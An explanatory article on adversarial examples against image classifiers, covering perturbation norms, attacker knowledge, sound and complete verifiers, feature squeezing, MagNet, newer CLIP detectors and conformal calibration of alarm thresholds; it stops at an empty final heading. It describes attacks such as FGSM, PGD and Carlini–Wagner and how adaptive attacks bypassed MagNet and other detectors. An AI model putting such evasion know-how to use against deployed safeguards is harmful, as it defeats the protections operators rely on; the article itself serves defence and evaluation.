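# Detecting adversarial examples and certifying robustness by sound over-approximation

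## Adversarial examples and the two errors a safeguard can make

An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In image recognition the change is often too small for a person to notice, so a network may label a picture a bird when a person still sees a truck. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters to work published in 2004. It credits two independent papers of 2013 with an effective way to produce them against neural networks by gradient optimisation, which follows the slope of the network's error with respect to each pixel. NIST still describes defending against them as a well-known challenge. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made small image changes without access to the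 target models, and these misled ten leading multimodal models 77.1% of the time on average.

One safeguard against adversarial examples is a detector, which flags an input as possibly adversarial or lets it pass. A well-known example is feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs on an image and a simplified version of it. The alternative is a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change up to a stated size alters the network's answer. Detectors and verifiers can both make errors, but of different kinds.

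### Classifiers, scores and margins

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does so by passing the input (for an image, a long list of pixel values) through a series of layers, the last of which yields one number per class. These numbers are the class scores, also known as logits. A softmax function then turns the scores z₁, …, z_C into positive numbers that add up to 1:

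pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

People commonly read the softmax values as probabilities, and the prediction is the class with the largest value. If the scores for truck, car and ship are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, the softmax values are about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so the prediction is "truck".

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. Here it is 1.5 over car and 3.5 over ship. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the prediction stays the same while every margin is positive, and a proof about the prediction needs only the scores. In an untargeted attack, any wrong prediction counts as a success, so the attacker has to push only one margin below zero. A targeted attack is harder because one particular wrong class must score higher than all the others.

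A softmax value describes the scores at one input and gives no information about how far a small change in the pixels would move them, so a high value is no sign of safety. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) built adversarial examples to be misclassified with high confidence, and these evaded several detectors more easily than examples that only just cross the decision boundary.

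Whether an image shows a truck depends on human perception, which nobody can write down as a formula, so researchers define the error relative to a starting image. In the version given in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), the attacker starts with a correctly classified seed image x and looks for an image x′ within a distance ε of x that the model classifies differently. This definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the image shows.

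### Measuring the change

The distance needs a unit of measurement, and three norms are in common use. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squares. The L0 norm counts how many values changed and ignores by how much. Take an image of four grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and two ways of altering it:

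| Change to the four pixels | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −4, 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| +3, +3, −3, +3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. An L∞ budget of 3 allows the lower row of the table but not the upper one, and an L2 budget of 5 does the reverse. A robustness claim is therefore incomplete without the norm. Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

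Most published figures come from three collections of images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels square. ImageNet holds about a million much larger photographs, which researchers commonly sort into a thousand classes. Results on one collection do not carry over to another. Carlini and Wagner note that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can be enough to change an ImageNet classification, whereas CIFAR-10 images require distortions about three times as large and MNIST images about ten times as large.

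Norm budgets are a crude model of what attackers do. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by a large amount, yet anyone would still give the picture the same label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the norm-bounded attacker a highly limited model of real threats, but defends its use because a network that fails inside a small norm ball will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. A network that withstands every attack inside the ball may still fail outside it.

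### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attacks still work, largely because adversarial examples transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute network, build adversarial examples against it, and find that many of them also fool the target.

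Whether an attacker knows about the defence is separate from whether it has access to the model's parameters. A fixed attack, which Xu and colleagues call static, is made without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner describe an "oblivious" attacker that works on the classifier itself but does not know there is a detector, so its attack is fixed. Their black-box attacker knows the detection scheme and how the defender trained it, but lacks its parameters and builds a copy to practise on. Its attack is therefore adaptive, even though it never sees the detector.

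Security engineers have long assumed that the enemy knows the system, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues apply it to defenses against adversarial examples and conclude that resisting fixed attacks is necessary but is, on its own, very weak evidence of robustness. A verifier does not face this problem in the same form, because a proof that covers every change within the budget includes any that a fully informed attacker would choose.

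### Misses and false alarms

A safeguard can make two errors: a miss, or false negative, when it lets an adversarial example pass, and a false alarm, or false positive, when it flags a clean input. A detector could avoid all misses by flagging every input, which would make it useless, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject", and counts the rejection of an unperturbed input as an error, so that a defence cannot succeed by rejecting every input. Carlini and Wagner think a practical detector would probably need a false-alarm rate well below 1%.

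A tester can estimate a detector's false alarm rate from a representative sample of clean inputs alone. To estimate the miss rate, the tester must also choose an attack, and a different attack may give a very different rate against the same detector.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier receives a network, a set of inputs and a property to prove. For robustness, the set is usually every input within the budget ε of some point x, and the property is that every margin is positive throughout the set. A successful proof is a certificate that the network's prediction is the same for every input in the set. The network can still give all of these inputs the same wrong label.

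Under the standard definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a verifier is sound if every property it declares proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) relate these terms to the two errors in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods. A sound verifier never misses a violation but may raise false alarms, while a complete verifier never raises false alarms but may miss violations if it is not also sound. A verifier with both properties would be ideal, but exact verification is NP-hard, so in practice the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Designers must therefore give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time, and Meng and colleagues find that recent tools commonly give up completeness.

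A verifier can certify robustness by over-approximating the set of outputs a network can produce from the permitted inputs. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, define this set as all the final-layer activations that a norm-bounded change to the input can reach. For a network of several layers, the set's shape is too irregular to search directly, so the verifier computes a simpler set that contains all of these outputs and may also contain outputs the network cannot produce from those inputs. The simpler set consists of outputs, or inner-layer activations when the verifier works through the network in stages, rather than images or attacks.

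A sound over-approximation can therefore fail to certify a safe prediction, but it cannot certify an unsafe one. Suppose the smallest margin the network can produce near x is 0.4, so the prediction is safe. An enclosure that puts the smallest margin at 0.1 yields a certificate. A looser one that puts it at −0.3 yields none, although no adversarial example exists, because the negative values belong to outputs that the network never produces. Now suppose the true smallest margin is −0.2. Every valid enclosure, tight or loose, contains that value, so no certificate can result. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise notes that solvers that over-approximate can return "violated" for a property that holds.

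A sound verifier can screen incoming inputs by flagging any it cannot certify. If an attacker starts from a clean image x that the network classifies correctly, the attacker might submit x′, a misclassified image within ε of x. Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x′. The network therefore makes different predictions within ε of x′, and a sound verifier cannot certify x′. A sound but incomplete verifier can raise false alarms, but it cannot miss an adversarial example if the attacker stayed within the norm and budget that the verifier checked.

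Even with a complete verifier, such a screen would raise some false alarms. Wong and Kolter point out that a normal input may lie so close to a boundary between classes that a small change would alter its label. A complete verifier would correctly decline to certify that input, so the screen would flag it even though it is clean.

Readers should also check which event a paper counts as "positive". *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "false negative" for a robust input that a loose verifier fails to certify, which someone screening for attacks would call a false alarm.

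### Bounding the worst case from both sides

The worst-case error is the share of test inputs that the network either gets wrong already or would get wrong after some change within the budget. Random trials are a poor way to find it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million of them have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. Attacks search for faults deliberately, and each success proves that one more input is vulnerable, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. The true error may be higher because, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) stress in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial examples.

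Certificates give an upper bound on the worst-case error. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists, and the remaining share is the upper bound. (For robustness instead of error, attacks give the upper bound and proofs the lower.) *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports figures from both attacks and certificates for the same networks. Two of the three networks below were trained with methods designed to make proofs easier. The third had adversarial training, which feeds a network adversarial examples with their correct labels. All budgets are in the L∞ norm.

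| Network and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for proofs, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 1.45% to 1.47% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for proofs, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 31.61% to 34.92% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 27.59% to about 100% |

On MNIST the bounds almost meet, leaving robustness undecided for only about two images in ten thousand. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network does better than its certified counterpart on clean images and under attack, and it may well be more robust. But the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so the only evidence for greater robustness is that one set of attacks did not do more damage. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that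 accuracy against a fixed set of attacks does not guarantee accuracy against any other attack.

Many of the field's headline results are one-sided in this way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at the larger budget of 8/255. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, is 53.44%. The most robust network has an accuracy of 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. Its worst-case error is therefore at least 24.72%, but the attacks give no upper bound on it.

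Someone who runs such a system has to use this evidence to decide, as each input arrives, whether to accept the classifier's answer or reject the input and fall back on something else. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base when it detects an adversarial input. A false alarm wastes a flight, whereas a miss leaves the drone acting on an answer that an attacker has corrupted. The number of needless returns an operator will accept to prevent one successful attack depends on how much the operator loses by using the fallback and whether the fallback is itself safe.

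## Building a detector by feature squeezing

A pixel in an ordinary colour image can take about 16 million different values, far more than anyone needs to recognise what the image shows. Xu and colleagues argue that this surplus detail gives attackers more opportunities to create adversarial examples. Their detector removes some of it with a simple image filter, which they call a squeezer, and checks whether the network's prediction changes. A clean image should get nearly the same prediction before and after squeezing. On an adversarial example, the filter often destroys the attacker's small alterations, so the prediction moves back towards the correct class. The method does not require modifying or retraining the network.

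### Scoring an image

The detector first runs the network on the image x as it arrived, which yields a list of softmax values g(x). It then squeezes the image, runs the same network on the squeezed version and adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. This sum is the L1 distance:

score(x) = |g₁(x) − g₁(x_sq)| + … + |g_C(x) − g_C(x_sq)|

Each list adds up to 1, so the score ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when each puts all its weight on a different class. Half the score is the share of the total weight that has moved between classes.

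Suppose a clean picture of a truck gets softmax values of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 for truck, car and ship, and 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03 after squeezing. Its score is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. An attacked picture of the same truck might get 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 before squeezing and 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 after it, for a score of 1.30. With a threshold of 1, the detector would pass the first picture and flag the second.

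An operator seldom knows which attack to expect, and no single filter works against all of them. The detector therefore applies several squeezers and keeps the highest score:

score_joint(x) = max(score₁(x), score₂(x), …)

If the joint score exceeds the threshold, the detector flags the image. Because the joint score is the maximum of the squeezers' scores, one effective squeezer is enough to flag an adversarial image. But the most destructive squeezer also determines the score of a clean image, which can add false alarms. Xu and colleagues found this trade-off acceptable in their trials and left better ways of combining the scores to later work. Each squeezer also requires one more run of the network, so a detector with three squeezers needs four runs per image.

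### Three ways to squeeze an image

The simplest squeezer reduces the bit depth, the number of binary digits that encode each colour value. For a value x between 0 and 1, reduction to i bits gives

x_sq = round(x(2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

At 4 bits, 2^i − 1 is 15, which leaves 16 levels spaced 17 steps apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with a brightness of 180 has x ≈ 0.706. Multiplying by 15 gives 10.59, which rounds to 11, and 11/15 corresponds to a brightness of 187. If an attacker raises the pixel by 8 steps to 188, the product is 11.06, which also rounds to 11, and the change disappears. If the attacker lowers it by 8 steps to 172, the product is 10.12, which rounds to 10 and gives a brightness of 170. The filter has then enlarged a change of 8 steps to one of 17. Bit-depth reduction erases a change only if the pixel stays on the same side of a rounding boundary.

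Reducing an image to 1 bit turns every value below 0.5 black and the rest white. This suits MNIST, whose digits look almost the same afterwards. A pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80 keeps the same squeezed value even after a change of 0.30. Colour photographs need more bits. Xu and colleagues could hardly tell images with 4 bits per colour channel from the originals, but noticed a loss of quality below that.

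Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small window around it. Suppose a 3 × 3 window in a dark area holds the values 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14, and an attacker sets the ninth pixel to 255. The median is 12, so the bright spot vanishes, whereas averaging would leave a grey smudge with a value of about 38. The filter removes isolated spots but mostly preserves the edges of objects.

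Non-local means, the third squeezer, replaces each small patch of an image with a weighted average of similar patches from a wider area around it. Averaging tends to cancel out random noise but keeps edges that all the patches share. The label "11-3-4" stands for a search area of 11 × 11 pixels, patches of 3 × 3 pixels and a filter strength of 4. Xu and colleagues did not use this filter on MNIST because handwritten digits have few similar patches to average.

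### Which squeezer undoes which change

To find out which attacks each filter counters, Xu and colleagues measured the network's accuracy on squeezed adversarial examples from several of them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, in a single step, in the direction that increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in several smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change, measured in the L2 norm, that crosses a decision boundary. JSMA, an L0 attack, makes large changes to the few pixels that most affect the target class. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attacks search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, with one version for each of the L∞, L2 and L0 norms.

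FGSM, BIM and DeepFool are untargeted. The researchers ran JSMA and the three CW attacks with two targets each, the next class in the list and the class with the lowest predicted probability, for a total of eleven attacks. They used all eleven on CIFAR-10, but dropped DeepFool on MNIST because it produced unrecognisable digits, and JSMA on ImageNet because their computer ran out of memory. None of the attacks was adapted to the detector.

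The table gives the accuracy for the CW attacks aimed at the next class.

| Images and squeezer | CW-L∞ | CW-L2 | CW-L0 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.43% |
| MNIST, 1-bit depth | 100% | 83% | 0% | 99.33% |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median | 43% | 51% | 67% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit depth | 69% | 84% | 7% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 84% | 87% | 88% | 89.29% |
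| CIFAR-10, non-local means (11-3-4) | 80% | 84% | 11% | 91.18% |

On MNIST, reducing images to 1-bit depth raises accuracy on the CW-L∞ examples from 0% to 100% but does not improve it on the CW-L0 examples. The L∞ attack altered about half the pixels, but its largest change averaged 0.25, too little to push a black pixel past the cutoff of 0.5. The L0 attack altered only about 5% of the pixels but changed some of them almost from black to white, and rounding preserves a change of that size. Median smoothing works against the L0 attack because most of the pixels around an altered one still have their original values.

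The 2 × 2 median filter does best against all three attacks on CIFAR-10, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by more than five percentage points. This loss matters less in a detector than it would if the squeezed image replaced the original, because the detector uses the squeezed prediction only for comparison. The detector still raises false alarms when squeezing a clean image substantially changes its prediction.

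Comparison also protects against an attack on the 1-bit filter. An attacker who knows the filter is there can submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with every pixel at either 0.49 or 0.51, and the filter will turn it into any black-and-white picture they choose. A system that classified only the squeezed image would accept that picture. Xu and colleagues point out that their detector can easily detect this attack because it also examines the original.

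Squeezers combine well with adversarial training because they change the input, not the network. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4, a network adversarially trained on changes of up to 0.3 had an accuracy of 14.84%. The ordinary network with a 1-bit filter reached 87.60%, and the two defences together reached 94.21%.

### Results against fixed attacks

For the detection experiment, Xu and colleagues ran every attack on the first 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset. They combined the resulting adversarial images with an equal number of clean ones, for totals of 2,000 on MNIST, 2,200 on CIFAR-10 and 1,800 on ImageNet, and split each collection randomly in half. They used one half to set the threshold, so that no more than 5% of its clean images scored above it, and measured the error rates on the other half.

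The researchers set the threshold without using adversarial examples, but they tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that detected the most attacks. The detection rates below are therefore probably somewhat optimistic, even for these attacks. They count only adversarial examples that fooled the network.

| Images | Squeezers | Threshold | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
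| MNIST | 1-bit depth, 2 × 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, 2 × 2 median, non-local means (13-3-2) | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, 2 × 2 median, non-local means (11-3-4) | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The false-alarm rate on ImageNet exceeded the 5% target, which applied only to the images used to set the threshold. The detectors also flagged 20% to 25% of the attacks that failed to fool the network. Flagging failed attacks can help an operator, since it may expose an attacker who is still searching for an image that works.

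The thresholds help to explain why the detector did so much better on MNIST. Squeezing hardly affects the network's predictions on clean digits, so a score of 0.003 is already suspicious. On CIFAR-10 the same filters disturb many clean images, so the threshold has to be much higher, and the detector raises an alarm only when more than 57% of the softmax weight moves between classes. An adversarial example that still gets the wrong label after squeezing will often score less than that. Squeezing CIFAR-10 images to 1-bit depth damages clean images so badly that a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 1.9997, at which the detector caught 1.3% of the adversarial examples.

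Detection rates also varied greatly between attacks. On CIFAR-10 the joint detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each of the six CW attacks, but only 77.4% from DeepFool, 55.0% from BIM and 20.8% from FGSM. On ImageNet it caught 64.4% of the BIM examples and 43.4% of the FGSM examples. These percentages are rough because each attack contributed only about fifty images to the test half, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. FGSM is also by far the fastest of these attacks, taking 0.02 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 225 seconds or more for the CW attacks in the L∞ and L0 norms.

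The overall figure of 84.53% is an average over a mix of attacks that the researchers chose, more than half of which were CW attacks. Someone who used only FGSM would get almost four in five successful adversarial examples past the detector, even without knowing that it existed. An adaptive attacker can also tailor the images to the squeezers.

Xu and colleagues suspect that their detector misses more FGSM and BIM examples because these attacks make larger changes than the newer ones, while the squeezers are suited to small changes. Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM made smaller changes on average than the CW-L∞ attack aimed at the next class, both in the L∞ norm (0.008 against 0.012) and in the L2 norm (0.37 against 0.45). The detector still caught only 55% of the BIM examples, compared with 98% of the CW-L∞ examples. Size alone cannot explain the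 difference, and the researchers list the low detection rates as a problem for future work.

### MagNet: a learned filter

Meng and Chen (2017) independently developed a similar defence, *MagNet*, which uses a learned filter. The filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a simpler internal representation and then reconstructs the image from it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should reproduce other clean images well and adversarial examples less well, so one MagNet detector flags an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction.

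Another detector compares the classifier's softmax values on the image and on its reconstruction, much as feature squeezing does, but measures the difference between the two probability distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If one class score far exceeds the rest for both images, both softmax values for that class are almost exactly 1 and their difference is too small to detect. Meng and Chen avoid this by dividing all the scores by a constant, 10 or 40, before applying softmax. Images that pass the detectors go through another autoencoder, the reformer, which is meant to remove any small adversarial changes before the image reaches the classifier.

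Meng and Chen counted MagNet as successful when it either flagged an adversarial image or classified it correctly after reforming it, so their rates are not comparable with those for feature squeezing. By this measure, MagNet succeeded on more than 99% of the adversarial examples from nine of ten fixed attacks on MNIST, and on 92.0% of those from CW-L0. On CIFAR-10 its success rates ranged from 76.3% to 100%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

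Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with MagNet, using only MagNet's detectors and adjusting their own thresholds to match its false-alarm rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.40% on MNIST, MagNet detected 95.61% of the successful adversarial examples and feature squeezing detected 78.75%. At 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 61.88% and MagNet 50.46%. MagNet also requires training autoencoders, which feature squeezing does not. Feature squeezing's detection rate on CIFAR-10 dropped by more than 22 percentage points when the false-alarm rate went from 4.93% to 1.28%, which shows how much the method depends on tolerating false alarms.

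Researchers soon found ways around MagNet. Meng and Chen themselves found that the reformer failed almost completely against an attacker who knew its parameters, so they proposed choosing at random among several autoencoders. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes an attack that used a copy of the defence to craft adversarial examples and beat the original more than 99% of the time. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that even attacks not adapted to MagNet could bypass it if they measured the size of the change in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

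### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues sort detectors into three families. The first uses sample statistics to measure how far an input lies from known clean data. The second consists of classifiers trained on clean and adversarial examples. The third, which includes feature squeezing and part of MagNet, uses prediction inconsistency, meaning disagreement between several predictions for the same input. All three are still in use, although many designs now combine more than one.

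Much of the recent work protects CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP classifies an image by finding the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Researchers often report a detector's performance as its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean image. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

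Test-time padding (*TTP*; Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is closely related to feature squeezing. It adds a plain border to the image and compares CLIP's embeddings before and after. The detector flags the image if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, is 0.8 or lower. With a black border, it distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an average accuracy of 98.5% across eight datasets. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a version of BIM with a random starting point.

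Other detectors measure other kinds of inconsistency. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes covering parts of the image in turn and measuring how unstable the prediction becomes. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) combines a test of output stability with a search for abrupt changes between successive layers of the network. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of pairs of models, with an AUC above 85% for every pair and above 95% for most. That detector improves as the attack gets stronger, because a larger change makes the two models' outputs differ more.

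In 2018, Xu and colleagues thought sample statistics were unlikely to detect adversarial examples, which differ so little from clean images. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *GeoDetect* for models such as CLIP. Under stated assumptions about the shape of the embedding space, they derive that an attack increases the expected distance between an image's embedding and that of a random clean image. Their detector measures that distance with standard statistics, such as the average distance to the nearest clean embeddings or the density of clean embeddings around the image. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also uses nearest neighbours and, like feature squeezing, is weaker against the simpler FGSM attack, with an AUC on CIFAR-10 of 88.0% for FGSM and 98.2% for PGD.

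Trained detectors differ mainly in what they measure. *FeatureLens* (2025) feeds 51 properties of the image itself, such as its frequencies, edges and textures, to simple classifiers. *NeuroTrace* (2026) uses graphs of the network's internal activity and is generally more than 96% accurate. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) record how strongly an image matches 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. They condense these measurements into 43 numbers and train a small network on them.

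Xu and colleagues warned that trained detectors tend to overfit the attacks in their training data. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested for this by training a detector on PGD and evaluating it on four other attacks. The detector kept most of its performance, with an AUC of 90.1% to 99.8%, compared with 91.0% to nearly 100% when the training and test attacks matched. The AUC fell to averages of 79.3% and 83.8% on two datasets when the attacks were adapted to the detector.

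Their results also show that a detector with a high AUC can still miss many adversarial examples. A reduced version of the detector had an AUC of 94.7% on CIFAR-10 but missed about a quarter of the PGD examples at a 5% false-alarm rate. The full version had an AUC of 98.7% and missed about 7%. On one dataset, with one version of CLIP, a simple check of the largest softmax value had a higher AUC than the trained detector against four of the five attacks, but on another dataset it did far worse.

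*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) tests detectors against a much stricter standard, with thresholds set for at most 0.1% false alarms, a fiftieth of the rate that Xu and colleagues allowed. Its own detector averages the scores of three small models trained on features from inside CLIP, and a separate linear classifier must confirm every alarm. Wan and Yang compared it with earlier methods on ImageNet, with L∞ changes of up to 3/255. The table gives the share of successful attacks that four of the detectors caught. GeoLID is an adaptation of GeoDetect, and APGD-DLR is a variant of PGD with a different objective.

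| Detector | False alarms | PGD | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.079% | 21.46% | 34.77% | 36.56% |
| GeoLID | 0.096% | 22.31% | 12.59% | 26.65% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.56% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean images and detected at least 99.48% of the examples from each of five attacks. Feature squeezing caught between 21% and 37%, far below the 86% reported in the original ImageNet experiment. The stricter threshold probably explains much of the gap, but the network and attacks also differed. The choice of attack can make a large difference. At the same threshold, TTP caught nearly all the AutoAttack examples but missed about 41% of those from APGD-DLR.

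VoteAlign had an advantage in this comparison because Wan and Yang trained it on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD images, generated with the same norm and budget as the test attacks. Feature squeezing and TTP used no adversarial examples for training. All of these results, including VoteAlign's near-perfect rates, are against fixed attacks.

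## Setting the alarm threshold and stating the error rates

Feature squeezing sets its threshold using only clean images, so that at most a small share of them, α, score above it. With a small correction, this bounds the false-alarm rate on new clean images. The miss rate has no comparable bound because the attacker chooses the adversarial examples.

### From clean scores to a bound

Suppose α is 5% and the operator has 20 clean images. If the threshold is the second-highest score, one image exceeds it, so the false alarm rate on the sample is exactly 5%. But a new clean image has a 2/21, or 9.5%, chance of exceeding the threshold, because its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, and the top two trigger an alarm.

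Conformal calibration corrects for this by counting the new image as well. In the version described by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the operator sorts the n clean scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the k-th, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 499 images and α = 5%, k is 500 × 0.95 = 475, so 24 of the clean scores lie above the threshold. A new clean score is equally likely to take any of 500 places and exceeds the threshold only in the top 25, so the probability of a false alarm is 25/500, or 5%. Ties between scores can only lower it. If k comes out larger than n, the sample is too small for the target and the detector must flag nothing. A 5% target requires at least 19 clean images, and a 0.1% target at least 999.

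The bound holds for any network, any score and any distribution of clean images. A detector that scored images at random would also satisfy it and would catch about 5% of attacks, so the bound is not evidence that the detector works.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that an average may not satisfy someone who has only one sample. For a given sample, and scores without ties, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 499 images this is Beta(25, 475), so the rate is between about 3.3% and 7.1% for 95% of samples. The relative spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nα), so strict targets require far more images. Even with 1,600 images, a detector calibrated to 1% may have a true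 false-alarm rate above 1.5%.

A higher threshold gives more assurance about the particular calibration set used. Wan and Yang use a Neyman–Pearson rule, which sets the threshold so that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. With 499 images and both α and δ at 5%, the threshold becomes the 483rd score instead of the 475th. The average false-alarm rate drops to 3.4%, but the detector misses more attacks. Wan and Yang set α to 0.1% and δ to 5%, and calibrated on 50,000 clean images.

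### Why the ImageNet detector missed its target

On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' detector had a false-alarm rate of 8.33% instead of the intended 5%. Each half of their collection held about 450 clean images, so the detector raised about 37 false alarms rather than 22 or 23.

Chance can explain the excess false alarms, since a random split produces at least this many about 3% of the time. A change in the kind of image is ruled out because Xu and colleagues divided a single collection at random. Their choice of squeezers may also have contributed. They picked the combination that detected the most attacks, which may have favoured one whose threshold happened to come out low, and a lower threshold produces more false alarms. Conformal calibration would hardly have helped, since with 450 images it moves the threshold up by only one place in the ranking.

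For anyone deploying this detector, the measured rate is a better guide than the target. With about 450 test images, a measured rate of 8.33% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 11%.

### When new images differ from the calibration images

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration scores and the new clean score are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this. The operator can break the assumption by calibrating on images the detector was trained on. A detector usually gives its training images lower scores than new clean images, which would make the threshold too low. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore requires separate data for fitting and calibration.

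The false-alarm guarantee also fails when the incoming images change. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system calibrated on morning pictures and used in the afternoon, when the light is different. Wan and Yang calibrated several detectors to a 0.5% false-alarm rate on ImageNet and tested them on other collections. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, GeoLID flagged 56.95% of the clean images, while feature squeezing flagged 0.45%. Recalibrating GeoLID on 3,000 EuroSAT images lowered its false-alarm rate to 0.2%, but its detection rate fell from 84% to 29%.

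Even a switch from training data to ordinary test data can raise the false-alarm rate. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data. With thresholds set to give a 10% false-alarm rate on training data, the detectors falsely flagged 19.4% of ordinary test data.

Operators who recalibrate on unlabeled live traffic cannot tell whether high scores come from a harmless change or from the inputs they want to catch. Balachandran derives a limit for the worst case, in which the unwanted inputs look exactly like the most unusual clean ones. If unwanted inputs make up a share π of the traffic, no label-free method that keeps the false alarm rate to α can catch more than α / (π + α(1 − π)) of them. For α = 10% and π = 5%, the limit is 69%.

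Even when exchangeability holds, the bound applies only to the false-alarm rate across all clean images. If 5% of them are night photographs, a detector could flag all of those and no other clean images without exceeding a 5% limit. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating separately for each group that matters.

### Why misses have no matching bound

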